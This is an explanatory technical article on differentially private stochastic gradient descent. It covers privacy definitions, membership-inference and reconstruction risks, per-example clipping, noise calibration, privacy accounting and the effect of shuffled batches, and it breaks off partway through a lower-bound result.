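# DP-SGD: how private training adds noise, what it costs in accuracy, and why hiding features costs more than hiding labels

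## What differential privacy promises about a trained model

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is the standard way to train a neural network so that the finished model reveals little about any one training example. Unlike ordinary training, it limits how far each example can move the model in a single update and adds random noise to the update. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the form of the method that most people now use. The noise lowers accuracy, sometimes by a lot, and much of the research since then concerns that loss.

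Differential privacy (DP), the guarantee behind DP-SGD, comes from earlier work on databases, where a hospital might want to publish the average length of a stay without revealing any patient's record. A trained network is more complicated than an average, but it is still a set of numbers computed from the records.

### How a model gives its data away

Training improves a network's performance on the training examples, so it usually ends up more confident about them than about similar examples from outside. An attacker can use that difference for membership inference, which means guessing whether a given example was in the training set. A correct guess is itself a privacy breach if the set consists of patients with one disease. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced what many researchers still regard as the strongest such attack.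 It involved training 256 "shadow" models, half with the example and half without, and checking which half the target model's confidence on the example resembled.

They also argued that average accuracy is the wrong score. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first hurts anyone. So the usual measure is the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few outsiders, such as 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% of members at that rate.

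Ordinary good practice removes much of this. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, reran the attack and found 10.3% of CIFAR-10 members when they copied the original training recipe. Standard measures against overfitting cut the figure to 2.7%, and starting from a network already trained on other images cut it to 0.5%. Those numbers matter when deciding whether to use DP, but they describe one attack, averaged over many examples. They don't limit what a better attack might find or how exposed the most unusual example is, and later attacks have broken several earlier defences that had no proof behind them.

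Reconstruction goes further and recovers the example itself. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave the attacker the model's weights and every training example except one. They trained a second network to turn weights into images, and it recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures from a classifier with only 55,000 weights. They concede that an attacker with that much knowledge is unrealistic. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) did not assume the attacker knew any of the other examples. They showed, with proofs for a simple kind of network and experiments on deeper ones, that the whole training set becomes recoverable once the number of weights is well above the number of examples times the number of values in each. Their demonstration used 100 images of 3,072 values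 each, which puts the threshold near 300,000 weights. For 50,000 such images, the product is about 150 million.

Text models also leak training data, though unevenly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that most models had not memorised most books. However, the researchers could extract nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with the opening words.

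### The definition

DP is a property of a randomized training procedure, so inspecting a single finished model cannot establish it. Training is differentially private if every possible result is almost equally likely whether the procedure runs on a dataset D or on a dataset D′ that differs in one example. An attacker would then have been almost as likely to find the same information in the published model if that example had been different or absent.

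Formally, a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The same holds with D and D′ swapped. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. If both were 0, the output would not depend on the data, so the model would be useless.

"Neighbouring" has two common meanings. In the first, one dataset is the other with a single example added or removed. Abadi and colleagues use this version, with an image and its label as the example. The US standards agency, NIST, calls it *unbounded differential privacy* because the size of the dataset can change. In the second meaning, one example is replaced with any other. NIST calls this *bounded differential privacy*; the size stays fixed, and the procedure may publish it without noise. *How to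 DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same ε is about twice as strong a guarantee under substitution, because a substitution amounts to one removal plus one addition. An ε of 8 under substitution is therefore roughly equivalent to an ε of 4 under adding and removing.

The neighbouring relation also settles what the guarantee protects. The doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* makes the general point that one can protect a different property simply by changing which datasets count as neighbours. For a labelled example there are three natural choices:

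- Whole example: neighbours differ in one example's features and label together, which is the protection that DP-SGD gives.
- Features only: neighbours differ in the input part of one example, such as the pixels of an image, while every label stays the same.
- Label only: neighbours differ in one label, and the attacker may know all the features.

### What ε does to an attacker's guess

Suppose an attacker already knows every record except one and wants to know whether a certain person is in the data. We can write the attacker's initial suspicion as odds, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 10% is 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. With δ = 0, that ratio is always between e^−ε and e^ε. The most the odds can grow is therefore a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

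| Suspicion before seeing the model | Highest possible at ε = 1 | Highest possible at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |

The first column of results sets a meaningful limit, but the second sets almost none. The same arithmetic applies to the membership attacks above. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders can find at most about 0.27% of members, far below the 10.3% that Jebreel and Sánchez found without protection. At ε = 8, the inequality would allow the attack to find almost all members.

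Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning work usually accepts ε values up to about 10, while simple database statistics normally stay below 1. One defence of a value as high as 8 is that the bound covers the worst case, an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows all the other data, and real attackers are weaker. Another is that the bound gives more protection against harder guesses. To infer membership, an attacker only has to guess yes or no, but to reconstruct an image, an attacker has to pick it out of an enormous number of candidates. Multiplying minute odds by 2,981, as ε = 8 allows, can still leave minute odds. Balle and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on what the attacker knows beforehand, reconstruction of a record fails as long as ε is small compared with the number of values in the record. So ε = 8 may be a decent guarantee against reconstruction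 but a poor one against membership inference.

The term δ allows for rare outcomes that break the ε bound. In the worst case, a procedure could publish each record outright with probability δ and still satisfy the definition. With N records, that would expose δN of them on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/N. Practice is looser. For example, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) used δ = 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is only half of 1/N. This is less alarming with Gaussian noise, which does not fail by publishing records outright. The same procedure also satisfies the definition at any smaller positive δ, with a somewhat larger ε. *On the `Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) showed that the interpretation in terms of an attacker's beliefs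 also holds for the version with δ, whatever the attacker already knows.

DP cannot stop people from learning things about you that follow from general patterns in the data. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains why. If changing any one record left the output the same, one could change the records one after another until the whole dataset was different, and the output would still be the same. A procedure that reveals nothing about any individual therefore cannot reveal anything about the dataset as a whole.

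The other limit is that the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single examples and a person contributed twenty of them, that person's protection is much weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for someone who contributed twenty examples.

### Adding the right amount of noise

Suppose 1,000 people each answer a question with a number between −1 and 1, and a surveyor wants to publish the average. Adding or removing one person changes the sum of the answers by at most 1, and this largest possible change is called the sensitivity of the sum. Under substitution, where one person's answer is replaced with another, the sensitivity would be 2, because a −1 could become a 1.

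The Gaussian mechanism adds to the sum a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

s = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the sensitivity. This classical formula holds for ε below 1, and sharper versions exist for larger values. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the square root comes to 4.84, so s is about 9.7. The surveyor then divides the noisy sum by 1,000, treating that number as public, and the published average is off by about 0.01. On a scale from −1 to 1 nobody would mind.

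With only 100 respondents, the noise on the sum would be just as large, and the error in the average would grow to about 0.1. The noise has to be large enough to hide one person, however many others there are, so its effect on the average shrinks as the number of respondents grows. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that it is more useful to ask how much data and computing power a good result takes than whether DP "works" for a given model.

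When the output is a list of numbers, Δ is the greatest Euclidean distance that one example can move the whole list, and each entry gets its own independent noise. If the answers had no upper or lower limit, one extreme answer could move the sum by any amount, so the sensitivity would be infinite and no finite amount of noise would be enough. The surveyor would first have to limit every answer to a fixed range, which would distort the extreme ones.

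Two further properties turn this small tool into something that can protect a long computation.

**Post-processing** a private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the data. The surveyor can round the average or use it in another calculation, and an attacker can study it indefinitely, without using any more of the privacy budget.

**Composition.** Each further use of the data weakens the privacy guarantee. If the surveyor publishes two averages with independent noise, a reader can combine them to cancel some of the noise. The probability of seeing both results is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε multiply and the ε's add. Two releases at ε = 0.5 therefore have a combined ε of at most 1. The δ's also add. For many releases, simple addition overstates the privacy loss, and tighter calculations exist.

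### Ordinary training, with CIFAR-10 as the example

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which gives the 3,072 values mentioned above. The dataset contains no private information. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) doubt that progress on such pictures carries over to medical images, where privacy matters more. They still recommend the dataset for private training from random starting weights because many non-private results are available for comparison.

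Without private training, accuracy above 95% on the test images is routine, while random guessing gets 10%. Jebreel and Sánchez reached 93.6% with a standard network trained on only about half of the images, and 97.0% when they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) uses 99.5% as its reference figure.

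A network of this kind is a function with p adjustable numbers, its weights w. Each training example i has a loss l_i(w), which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. The gradient ∇l_i(w) is a list of p numbers, one per weight, that points in the direction that increases the loss on example i fastest. Moving the weights slightly in the opposite direction therefore lowers that loss.

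Computing this for all 50,000 images before every move would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random batch of B examples, averages their gradients and takes one step:

w_new = w − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇l_i(w),

where the sum runs over the batch and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. With batches of 500 images, 100 steps use as many examples as the training set contains, and that is one epoch. Training usually lasts for many epochs, so each image influences the weights again and again.

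DP-SGD adds noise at each training step rather than to the final weights. Abadi and colleagues explain that nobody has a useful bound on how much one example can change the final weights after a long training run, and that noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless. A single step is easier to analyze because the data enter it only through a sum of gradients, like the surveyor's sum of answers. If each noisy sum is private, the weights computed from it are also private by post-processing, and composition gives the total privacy loss over all the steps. But the gradient of one example has no natural upper limit on its length, so DP-SGD clips each gradient to a maximum length before adding the noise.

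## Carrying out one DP-SGD update

Let C be the clipping norm, the greatest length that one example's gradient may keep. One DP-SGD update is then

w_new = w − η · (1/B) · [ Σ clip(∇l_i(w)) + σC · ξ ], with clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

Here ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g, and ξ is a list of p independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise multiplier σ sets the amount of noise, and its value follows from the privacy budget. A whole training run looks like this:

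```
repeat T times:
    batch = include each of the N examples with probability q
    total = 0
    for each example i in batch:
        g = gradient of l_i at w
        total = total + g * min(1, C / length(g))
    total = total + noise of standard deviation σC in each coordinate
    w = w - η * total / B
```

The first line of the loop includes each example independently with probability q, which is called Poisson sampling. The number of examples in the batch therefore varies around its expected value, B = qN. The last line divides by B rather than the actual batch size, because the actual size depends on who is in the data. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018) point out in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* that the result is still correct on average, and that the actual batch size must stay secret unless noise is added to it too. If the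 batch is empty, the algorithm still adds noise and takes a step.

Many programs shuffle the data and process it in fixed-size batches instead of using Poisson sampling, as *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) documents. According to McKenna, Andrew and colleagues in *JAX-Privacy* (2026), replacing Poisson sampling this way hardly affects accuracy but invalidates the stated privacy guarantee, which assumes it.

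### One update by hand

A model has two weights, currently w = (0.5, −0.2), and trains on a batch of B = 3 examples with C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.5.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−1.5, 2) | 2.5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (1.8, 5.6) | | (0.3, 1.2) |

Clipping shortens the first and third gradients to length 1 without changing their direction, and leaves the second unchanged. The noise has standard deviation σC = 1 in each coordinate. If the two draws are 0.9 and −0.6, the noisy sum is (1.2, 0.6), and dividing by 3 gives (0.4, 0.2). Subtracting half of that from the weights gives new weights of (0.3, −0.3).

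Without the noise, the weights would have been (0.45, −0.4). The noise made the first weight move four times as far and the second half as far. In a batch of 3,000 examples with the same mix of gradients, the clipped sum would be (300, 1,200), and the same two noise draws would change it by less than 1%.

Removing example 1 changes the clipped sum from (0.3, 1.2) to (−0.3, 0.4), a distance of exactly 1. Adding or removing any one example moves the sum by at most C, so the sum's sensitivity is C and the Gaussian mechanism applies. (If neighbouring datasets differ by a substitution, the sensitivity is 2C.) Without clipping, removing example 1 would have moved the sum by 5. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) notes that a single record can even push the gradient past the largest number the computer can represent.

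### Why each example needs its own clipping

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, to keep a run stable. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping once, after averaging, is usually enough for that purpose. It works poorly for privacy, because one example with an enormous gradient can reverse the average, so that after clipping it has length C in the opposite direction. The sensitivity of a gradient clipped as a whole is therefore 2C, as *DataGuard* (2026) states.

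With per-example clipping, one example can move the average by at most C/B. For a batch of 4,096, clipping the average instead would require 8,192 times as much noise on that average to give the same protection in each step. Per-example clipping makes DP-SGD slow and awkward to run, but without it, averaging over a large batch would bring little benefit.

### Where the noise goes

Adding noise once, to the finished weights, works for some simpler models but not for deep networks, because there is no useful bound on how much one example can affect a deep network's weights. Ponomareva and colleagues describe methods that add noise to the trained weights of a logistic regression, or to its loss function before training, and reach an ε of 1 or less with only a slight loss of accuracy. But the proofs require a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and training that reaches that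 point. Deep networks meet neither condition. Even for small models that meet both, Ponomareva and colleagues report that well-tuned noisy gradient descent has given better results.

Part of the reason may be that later training steps can correct some of the error from noise in the gradients, because they compute new gradients at the weights that the earlier noise produced. When the noise is added at the end, no steps remain to correct it.

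DP-SGD adds noise with the same standard deviation to every coordinate because clipping limits a gradient's length but not its direction. Example 1 moved the sum by (0.6, 0.8), but a different example could have moved it by (1, 0) or (0, −1). If the first coordinate got less noise than the second, a change of (1, 0) would be easier to detect than a change of (0, −1). Normal noise with equal standard deviation in every coordinate hides a change of length C equally well, whatever its direction. In a network with a million weights, DP-SGD adds this noise to all million coordinates, including those for weights that most examples barely affect.

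Different parts of a model can get different amounts of noise. McMahan and colleagues divide the weights into groups, such as one per layer, and give each group its own clipping norm and noise level. The groups' privacy losses then combine. If two groups each get noise with a standard deviation equal to their own clipping norm (σ = 1), together they offer only the protection of a single group with σ = 0.71. On CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues saw that gradients in the last layer were about twice as long as in the other layers they trained, and they set the clipping norms in the same ratio. McMahan and colleagues warn that, strictly speaking, choosing clipping norms by looking at private gradients uses some of the privacy budget.

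### How DP-SGD became the default

Gradient descent with noisy updates predates private deep learning. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, credit Williams and McSherry with studying it first. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate followed in 2013 with a private form of SGD for linear classifiers. They did not need clipping because the loss they used already limited the length of each gradient.

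Bassily and colleagues extended the theory to all convex losses whose gradients have a known maximum length. Their algorithm picks one random example per step, adds noise to its gradient and moves the weights. Because an observer does not know which example it picked, the algorithm can run many steps with little loss of privacy. It needs N² steps for N training examples, which would be 2.5 billion steps for CIFAR-10.

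Abadi and colleagues turned this into a method for deep networks in 2016. They clipped each example's gradient rather than relying on a known maximum length, so the training loss could have any shape. They also drew examples in groups instead of one at a time, and calculated the total privacy loss much more tightly.

DP-SGD spread largely because it works with any model that learns from gradients, as long as each example has its own gradient. Other optimizers, such as Adam, can also use the noisy gradient, because anything they do with it is post-processing and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

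De and colleagues explain that the standard analysis adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, so the guarantee also covers publishing every intermediate model under the same budget. They used this to average the weights from many steps, which raised accuracy without additional privacy loss. But an attacker usually sees only the final model, and McKenna and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that an attacker can see every intermediate one. Someone who publishes only the final weights may therefore be adding more noise than they need.

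### What it costs to run

Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients over the batch, which the software computes directly and stores as one list of p numbers. Simple implementations of DP-SGD store one such list for each example. For an image network with 86.6 million weights, at four bytes each, each list takes about 350 megabytes.

*Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a network of this size. A GPU with 40 GB of memory could handle 268 images at a time in ordinary training, but only 35 with Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD. For the same number of images, the backward pass, which computes the gradients, took 681 milliseconds with Opacus and 164 in ordinary training. Across the models tested, private training processed between 2.6 and 8 times fewer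 images per second, and wide convolutional networks slowed down the most.

Much of this overhead is avoidable because clipping requires only the length of each gradient, which can be found without computing the full gradient. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. One image's gradient for that layer has a million entries, but each entry is the product of an input value and the derivative of the loss with respect to an output. The gradient's length is the length of the input vector times the length of the derivative vector, so it can be computed from just 2,000 numbers.

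This trick is called ghost clipping, and *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) describes the procedure. A first backward pass finds each layer's contribution to the squared length of an example's gradient, and the sum of these contributions determines the example's clipping factor. The program then multiplies each example's loss by its factor, and a second backward pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients without storing them individually. In tests by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, ghost clipping raised the number of images that fit in memory from 35 to 257. Such efficient clipping methods roughly halved the slowdown.

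The method's sum over layers is correct only if each layer has its own weights, but some language models use the same matrix to read words in and to predict the next word. Long texts are also difficult because one layer processes many words of the same example. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) gives the memory per example as proportional to the square of the text length or of the layer's width, whichever is smaller, which becomes prohibitive at large scale. McKenna and colleagues add that the method needs special code for each type of layer and that checking this code takes expertise.

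Their own library, written for Google's JAX framework, relies on efficient compilation instead of ghost clipping. On a consumer graphics card, it trained convolutional networks at 41% to 50% of ordinary speed and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at 62% to 75%. They also tested three state space models, another design for sequences, and two of them lost almost no speed. Opacus was more than ten times slower than ordinary training in some of the same tests. The slowdown from DP-SGD therefore depends mostly on the software and the type of network.

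DP-SGD usually needs batches far larger than memory can hold. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, for example, used an expected batch size of 25,000. Programs can handle this with virtual batches: they split the batch into pieces that fit in memory, clip and sum the gradients piece by piece, and update the model only after the last piece. This changes neither the result nor the privacy guarantee, as long as the total noise stays the same. A program that mistakenly added the full noise to each of 100 pieces would add noise with ten times the intended standard deviation.

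In JAX-Privacy, a "microbatch" is one of these pieces. In the older library TensorFlow Privacy, as McMahan and colleagues describe it, the word means a handful of examples whose gradients the program averages *before* clipping. Averaging first saves time but weakens the signal relative to the noise, because 100 examples in microbatches of ten supply only ten clipped gradients. A microbatch size of one avoids this loss, so it is the better setting for a baseline run with that library if the extra time is acceptable.

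DP-SGD can't be used with batch normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network using their mean and spread over the whole batch. Until recently, almost every standard image network contained these layers, which make training faster and more stable. But if one photograph leaves the batch, the mean changes, and so does the gradient of every other photograph. Clipping still limits each gradient to length C, but all of them can now change at once, so in the worst case their sum moves by almost 2BC instead of C. The noise is far too small to hide a change that large.

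The problem would not show up during training. McKenna and colleagues warn that a broken privacy mechanism often looks like a success, because the model trains smoothly and its accuracy improves. The usual fix is a normalization layer that works on each example separately. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that group normalization was the most common choice among studies that named one.

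The alternative is to keep batch normalization and clip the whole batch's gradient, even though this makes the sensitivity much higher. *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) tried this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, and batch normalization raised accuracy by about 5%. In the same experiments, per-example clipping reached only 18% to 22% accuracy on an 18-layer network without normalization. This result is weak evidence against per-example clipping, because De and colleagues had already used it to train a 40-layer network with group normalization to 81.4% accuracy.

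## Choosing the noise that meets a privacy budget

Someone setting up a DP-SGD run usually fixes ε and δ, chooses a batch size and a number of steps T, then looks for the smallest σ that keeps the whole run within the budget. A privacy accountant computes ε from σ, q, T and δ, so a program can try values of σ until the computed ε is just low enough.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each batch contains 1% of the data on average, so 10,000 steps make 100 epochs.

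### Why random batches help

Suppose an attacker knows that a certain example was in a certain batch. With σ = 4, the noisy sum for that batch has an ε of about 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁷. If the attacker doesn't know who was in the batch, the protection is much stronger. With probability 1 − q the example was absent, and then the sum has the same distribution as if the example had never been in the dataset. Only the remaining share q of the probability can differ, by a factor of at most e^ε₀, where ε₀ is the value for a known batch. The ratio in the definition of DP is therefore at most 1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1), and the ε of the step falls to

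ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)),

which is close to qε₀ when ε₀ is small. Here it falls from 1.2 to 0.023, and δ also shrinks by the factor q. This effect, amplification by subsampling, depends on keeping the membership of each batch secret.

Adding up the ε of all 10,000 steps still gives a total of about 230, which guarantees practically nothing. The strong composition theorem, a tighter general rule, gives 9.34. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues invented for DP-SGD, gives 1.26. The three numbers differ only because some proofs give tighter bounds than others on the same run with the same noise.

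### Adding up the privacy loss

Let D contain the example and let D′ be the same dataset without it. The privacy loss of an output o is

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

A positive loss is evidence that the example was in the data, and a negative loss is evidence that it was not. If the loss c exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP.

For one noisy sum with a known batch, c follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. At σ = 4 these are 0.03 and 0.25, so c is negative about 45% of the time, which means the evidence favors the wrong conclusion. Over a long run, positive and negative values of c largely cancel. The mean of the total grows in proportion to T, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √T. Adding the ε's ignores this cancellation because it assumes the worst case for the example at every step.

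Sampling multiplies the standard deviation of each step's privacy loss by about q and its mean by about q². After T steps, the total loss therefore has a standard deviation of about r = q√T/σ and a mean of about r²/2. In the published case r is 0.25, so 10,000 sampled steps reveal about as much as one step in which the attacker knows the batch.

The moments accountant turns this into a proof. For a positive number λ, the log moment of the loss is

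α(λ) = ln E[e^(λc)],

where the average runs over the outputs of M(D). The losses of successive steps add, so the factors e^(λc) multiply. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Each step of DP-SGD depends on the weights that earlier steps produced, but the log moments still add as long as the bound for each step holds whatever came before it.

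Markov's inequality then gives the way back to ε and δ:

Pr[c ≥ ε] ≤ e^(α(λ) − λε).

This holds for every λ, so the accountant computes δ for many values of λ and uses the smallest. Abadi and colleagues found that values up to 32 were enough for the settings they considered.

When σ is fairly large, the log moment of one sampled step is close to q²λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²). For T steps it is λ(λ + 1)r²/2, and the best λ is ε/r² − 1/2. Putting that back into the bound gives a formula that appears in *TAN Without a Burn*, by Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022):

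ε ≈ r²/2 + r√(2 ln(1/δ)).

For ε around 1 or below, the first term hardly matters. Without it,

ε ≈ q√(2T ln(1/δ))/σ, or σ ≈ q√(2T ln(1/δ))/ε.

In the published case, this gives an ε of 1.20, or 1.23 with the first term included, compared with 1.26 from the accountant. Taking four times as many steps should double ε, and Abadi and colleagues report 2.55 for 40,000 steps. Strong composition gives 24.22 for the same number of steps.

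Keeping the first term is better at larger budgets. For example, Sander and colleagues use CIFAR-10 with an expected batch size of 4,096 and 2,500 steps as a reference setting. For a budget of ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵, the short formula gives σ ≈ 2.5 and the full one gives 2.8. Either value is a good starting point for the search, but only an accountant's output belongs in a report of the results.

### What the noise does to the average gradient

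DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by B, so the noise on the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B in each coordinate. Since B = qN, inserting the formula for σ gives

σC/B ≈ C√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (εN).

The sampling rate cancels out. Doubling the batch size doubles the noise needed, because each example takes part twice as often, but that noise is then divided by the doubled batch size. The remaining factors are the amount of data, the number of steps and the privacy budget. Doubling the data halves the noise, while quadrupling the steps or halving ε doubles it. This is the noise in each of the network's p coordinates.

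Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, proved that the cancellation is exact in the limit of infinitely many steps. Earlier arguments relied on accountants that overestimate ε, so small batches might still have been better under a perfect accountant. They also point out that the added noise is only part of the error in a DP-SGD step. The rest comes from using a random batch instead of the whole dataset, and it always shrinks as batches grow. For a fixed number of steps, a larger batch therefore gives a more accurate gradient, although each step takes more computing time.

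### Why very small batches do worse

The formula allows σ to fall with the batch size, but it stops working when σ gets too small. Abadi and colleagues proved the formula, up to constant factors, only for ε < c₁q²T, where c₁ is an unspecified constant. This limit arises because the approximation for the log moment holds only while λ is at most a few times σ², and the best λ is about εσ²/(q²T). Sander and colleagues give a simpler test, which is that the formula is reliable when σ is above 2.

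Below that, an example rarely enters a batch, but when it does, its gradient stands out from the noise. These rare, large privacy losses dominate the log moments. An approximation that Sander and colleagues cite replaces r with q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). This is only 2% larger than q√T/σ at σ = 4, but 31% larger at σ = 1 and 3.7 times as large at σ = 0.5. If both q and σ are cut to an eighth of their values in the published case, the simple formula still gives an ε of 1.2, but the true ε is several times higher. Sander and colleagues call this surge a "privacy wall" and see no meaningful guarantee below σ = 0.5.

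The same limit looks different when the number of epochs is fixed. For E epochs, q = E/T, so the condition of Abadi and colleagues becomes T < c₁E²/ε. van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Bringing Differential Private SGD to Practice*, analysed runs with more steps than that. They showed that for ε below 0.5

σ = √( 2(ε + ln(1/δ))/ε )

is then sufficient, however many steps there are. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this is about 6.9. They present it as good news, because extra steps no longer require extra noise. But with the epochs fixed, extra steps mean smaller batches. If σ stays the same while B halves, the noise on the averaged gradient doubles, whereas within the formula's range it would grow by only 41%. Numerical tests by Räisä and colleagues agree that large batches have a further advantage outside that range.

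### What later accountants changed

Most later work on DP-SGD used Rényi accounting, which is closely related to the moments accountant. It tracks the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1, which equals the log moment α(λ) divided by λ. These divergences also add up over steps, and better conversions back to ε and δ have made the privacy bounds slightly tighter.

Numerical accountants compute the whole distribution of the privacy loss for one step, rather than its moments, and convolve T copies of it to get the distribution of the total loss c over T steps. They then compute δ as the average of 1 − e^(ε − c) over all outcomes, counting outcomes where c is at most ε as zero. This is less than the probability that c exceeds ε, because a loss slightly above ε counts as only a slight violation. The method can give tight upper and lower bounds on the true ε.

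How much a numerical accountant lowers ε depends on the run. The published case resembles a single Gaussian release with an exact ε of about 0.93, so a numerical accountant should report slightly more than 0.93, compared with the original 1.26. The difference is larger when there is little noise. For one epoch of 10,000 steps at σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* reports an ε of 3.43 from Rényi accounting and 1.96 from a numerical accountant. Comparing an old result with a new one at "the same ε" may therefore be unfair to the old one. Recomputing the old result's ε requires only σ, q, T and δ.

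### Shuffled batches need different accounting

Everything so far assumes Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling in their analysis because it was easier to analyse. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) explains that shuffling remains popular because ordinary training already does it, so developers can add DP to an existing program without redesigning it.

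*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* calculated the difference for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling protected the data barely better than processing it in a fixed order known to the attacker. At σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, δ was below 0.000012 with Poisson sampling but at least 0.226 with shuffling.

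The reason is that shuffled batches have a fixed size. Suppose the target example adds 1 to the sum of its batch and every other example subtracts 1. In a shuffled batch of size b, the target takes another example's place, so its batch sums to −b + 2 and the others sum to −b. An attacker can guess that the target is in the batch with the highest sum, and a correct guess removes the benefit of random batches. With Poisson sampling, the target joins a batch without displacing another example, so the other examples carry no information about where it is.

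A DP guarantee must hold for every dataset, so the gap matters even though it may be smaller on real data, where gradients don't line up like this. The proofs in that paper covered a single epoch. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) then found substantial gaps over many epochs as well.

One remedy is Poisson sampling. It is awkward with large datasets because reading random examples is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and many programs and chips are designed for batches of a fixed size. Chua and colleagues built a version for large datasets that relies on massively parallel computation.

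The other remedy is to keep shuffling and report a guarantee that holds for it. Shuffling is at least as private as a fixed order, in which each example is used once per epoch with no amplification. E epochs in a fixed order are as private as one Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ/√E. For the CIFAR-10 run above, with σ = 2.8 and about 205 epochs, this gives an upper bound on ε of about 34 instead of 8. The true ε for the shuffled run may be lower.

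### A lower limit on the noise

In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk proved an explicit lower limit on σ for shuffled training in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They considered one epoch of M steps, with equal-sized batches that use every example once. They assumed that the attacker sees every noisy update, the batch sizes and the sum of all clipped gradients except the target's, and that the target's gradient reaches the full clipping length C. These are the usual worst-case assumptions behind DP.

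After subtracting everything known, the attacker has M numbers. If the target was absent, all of them are pure noise. If it was present, one of them, at a random position, is higher by C. A simple attack is to look at the largest number and see whether it exceeds C. The largest of M draws of pure noise is typically no more than about σC√(2 ln M), so the attack works well when σ is smaller than 1/√(2 ln M). Ertan and van Dijk proved that every such run satisfies

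σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

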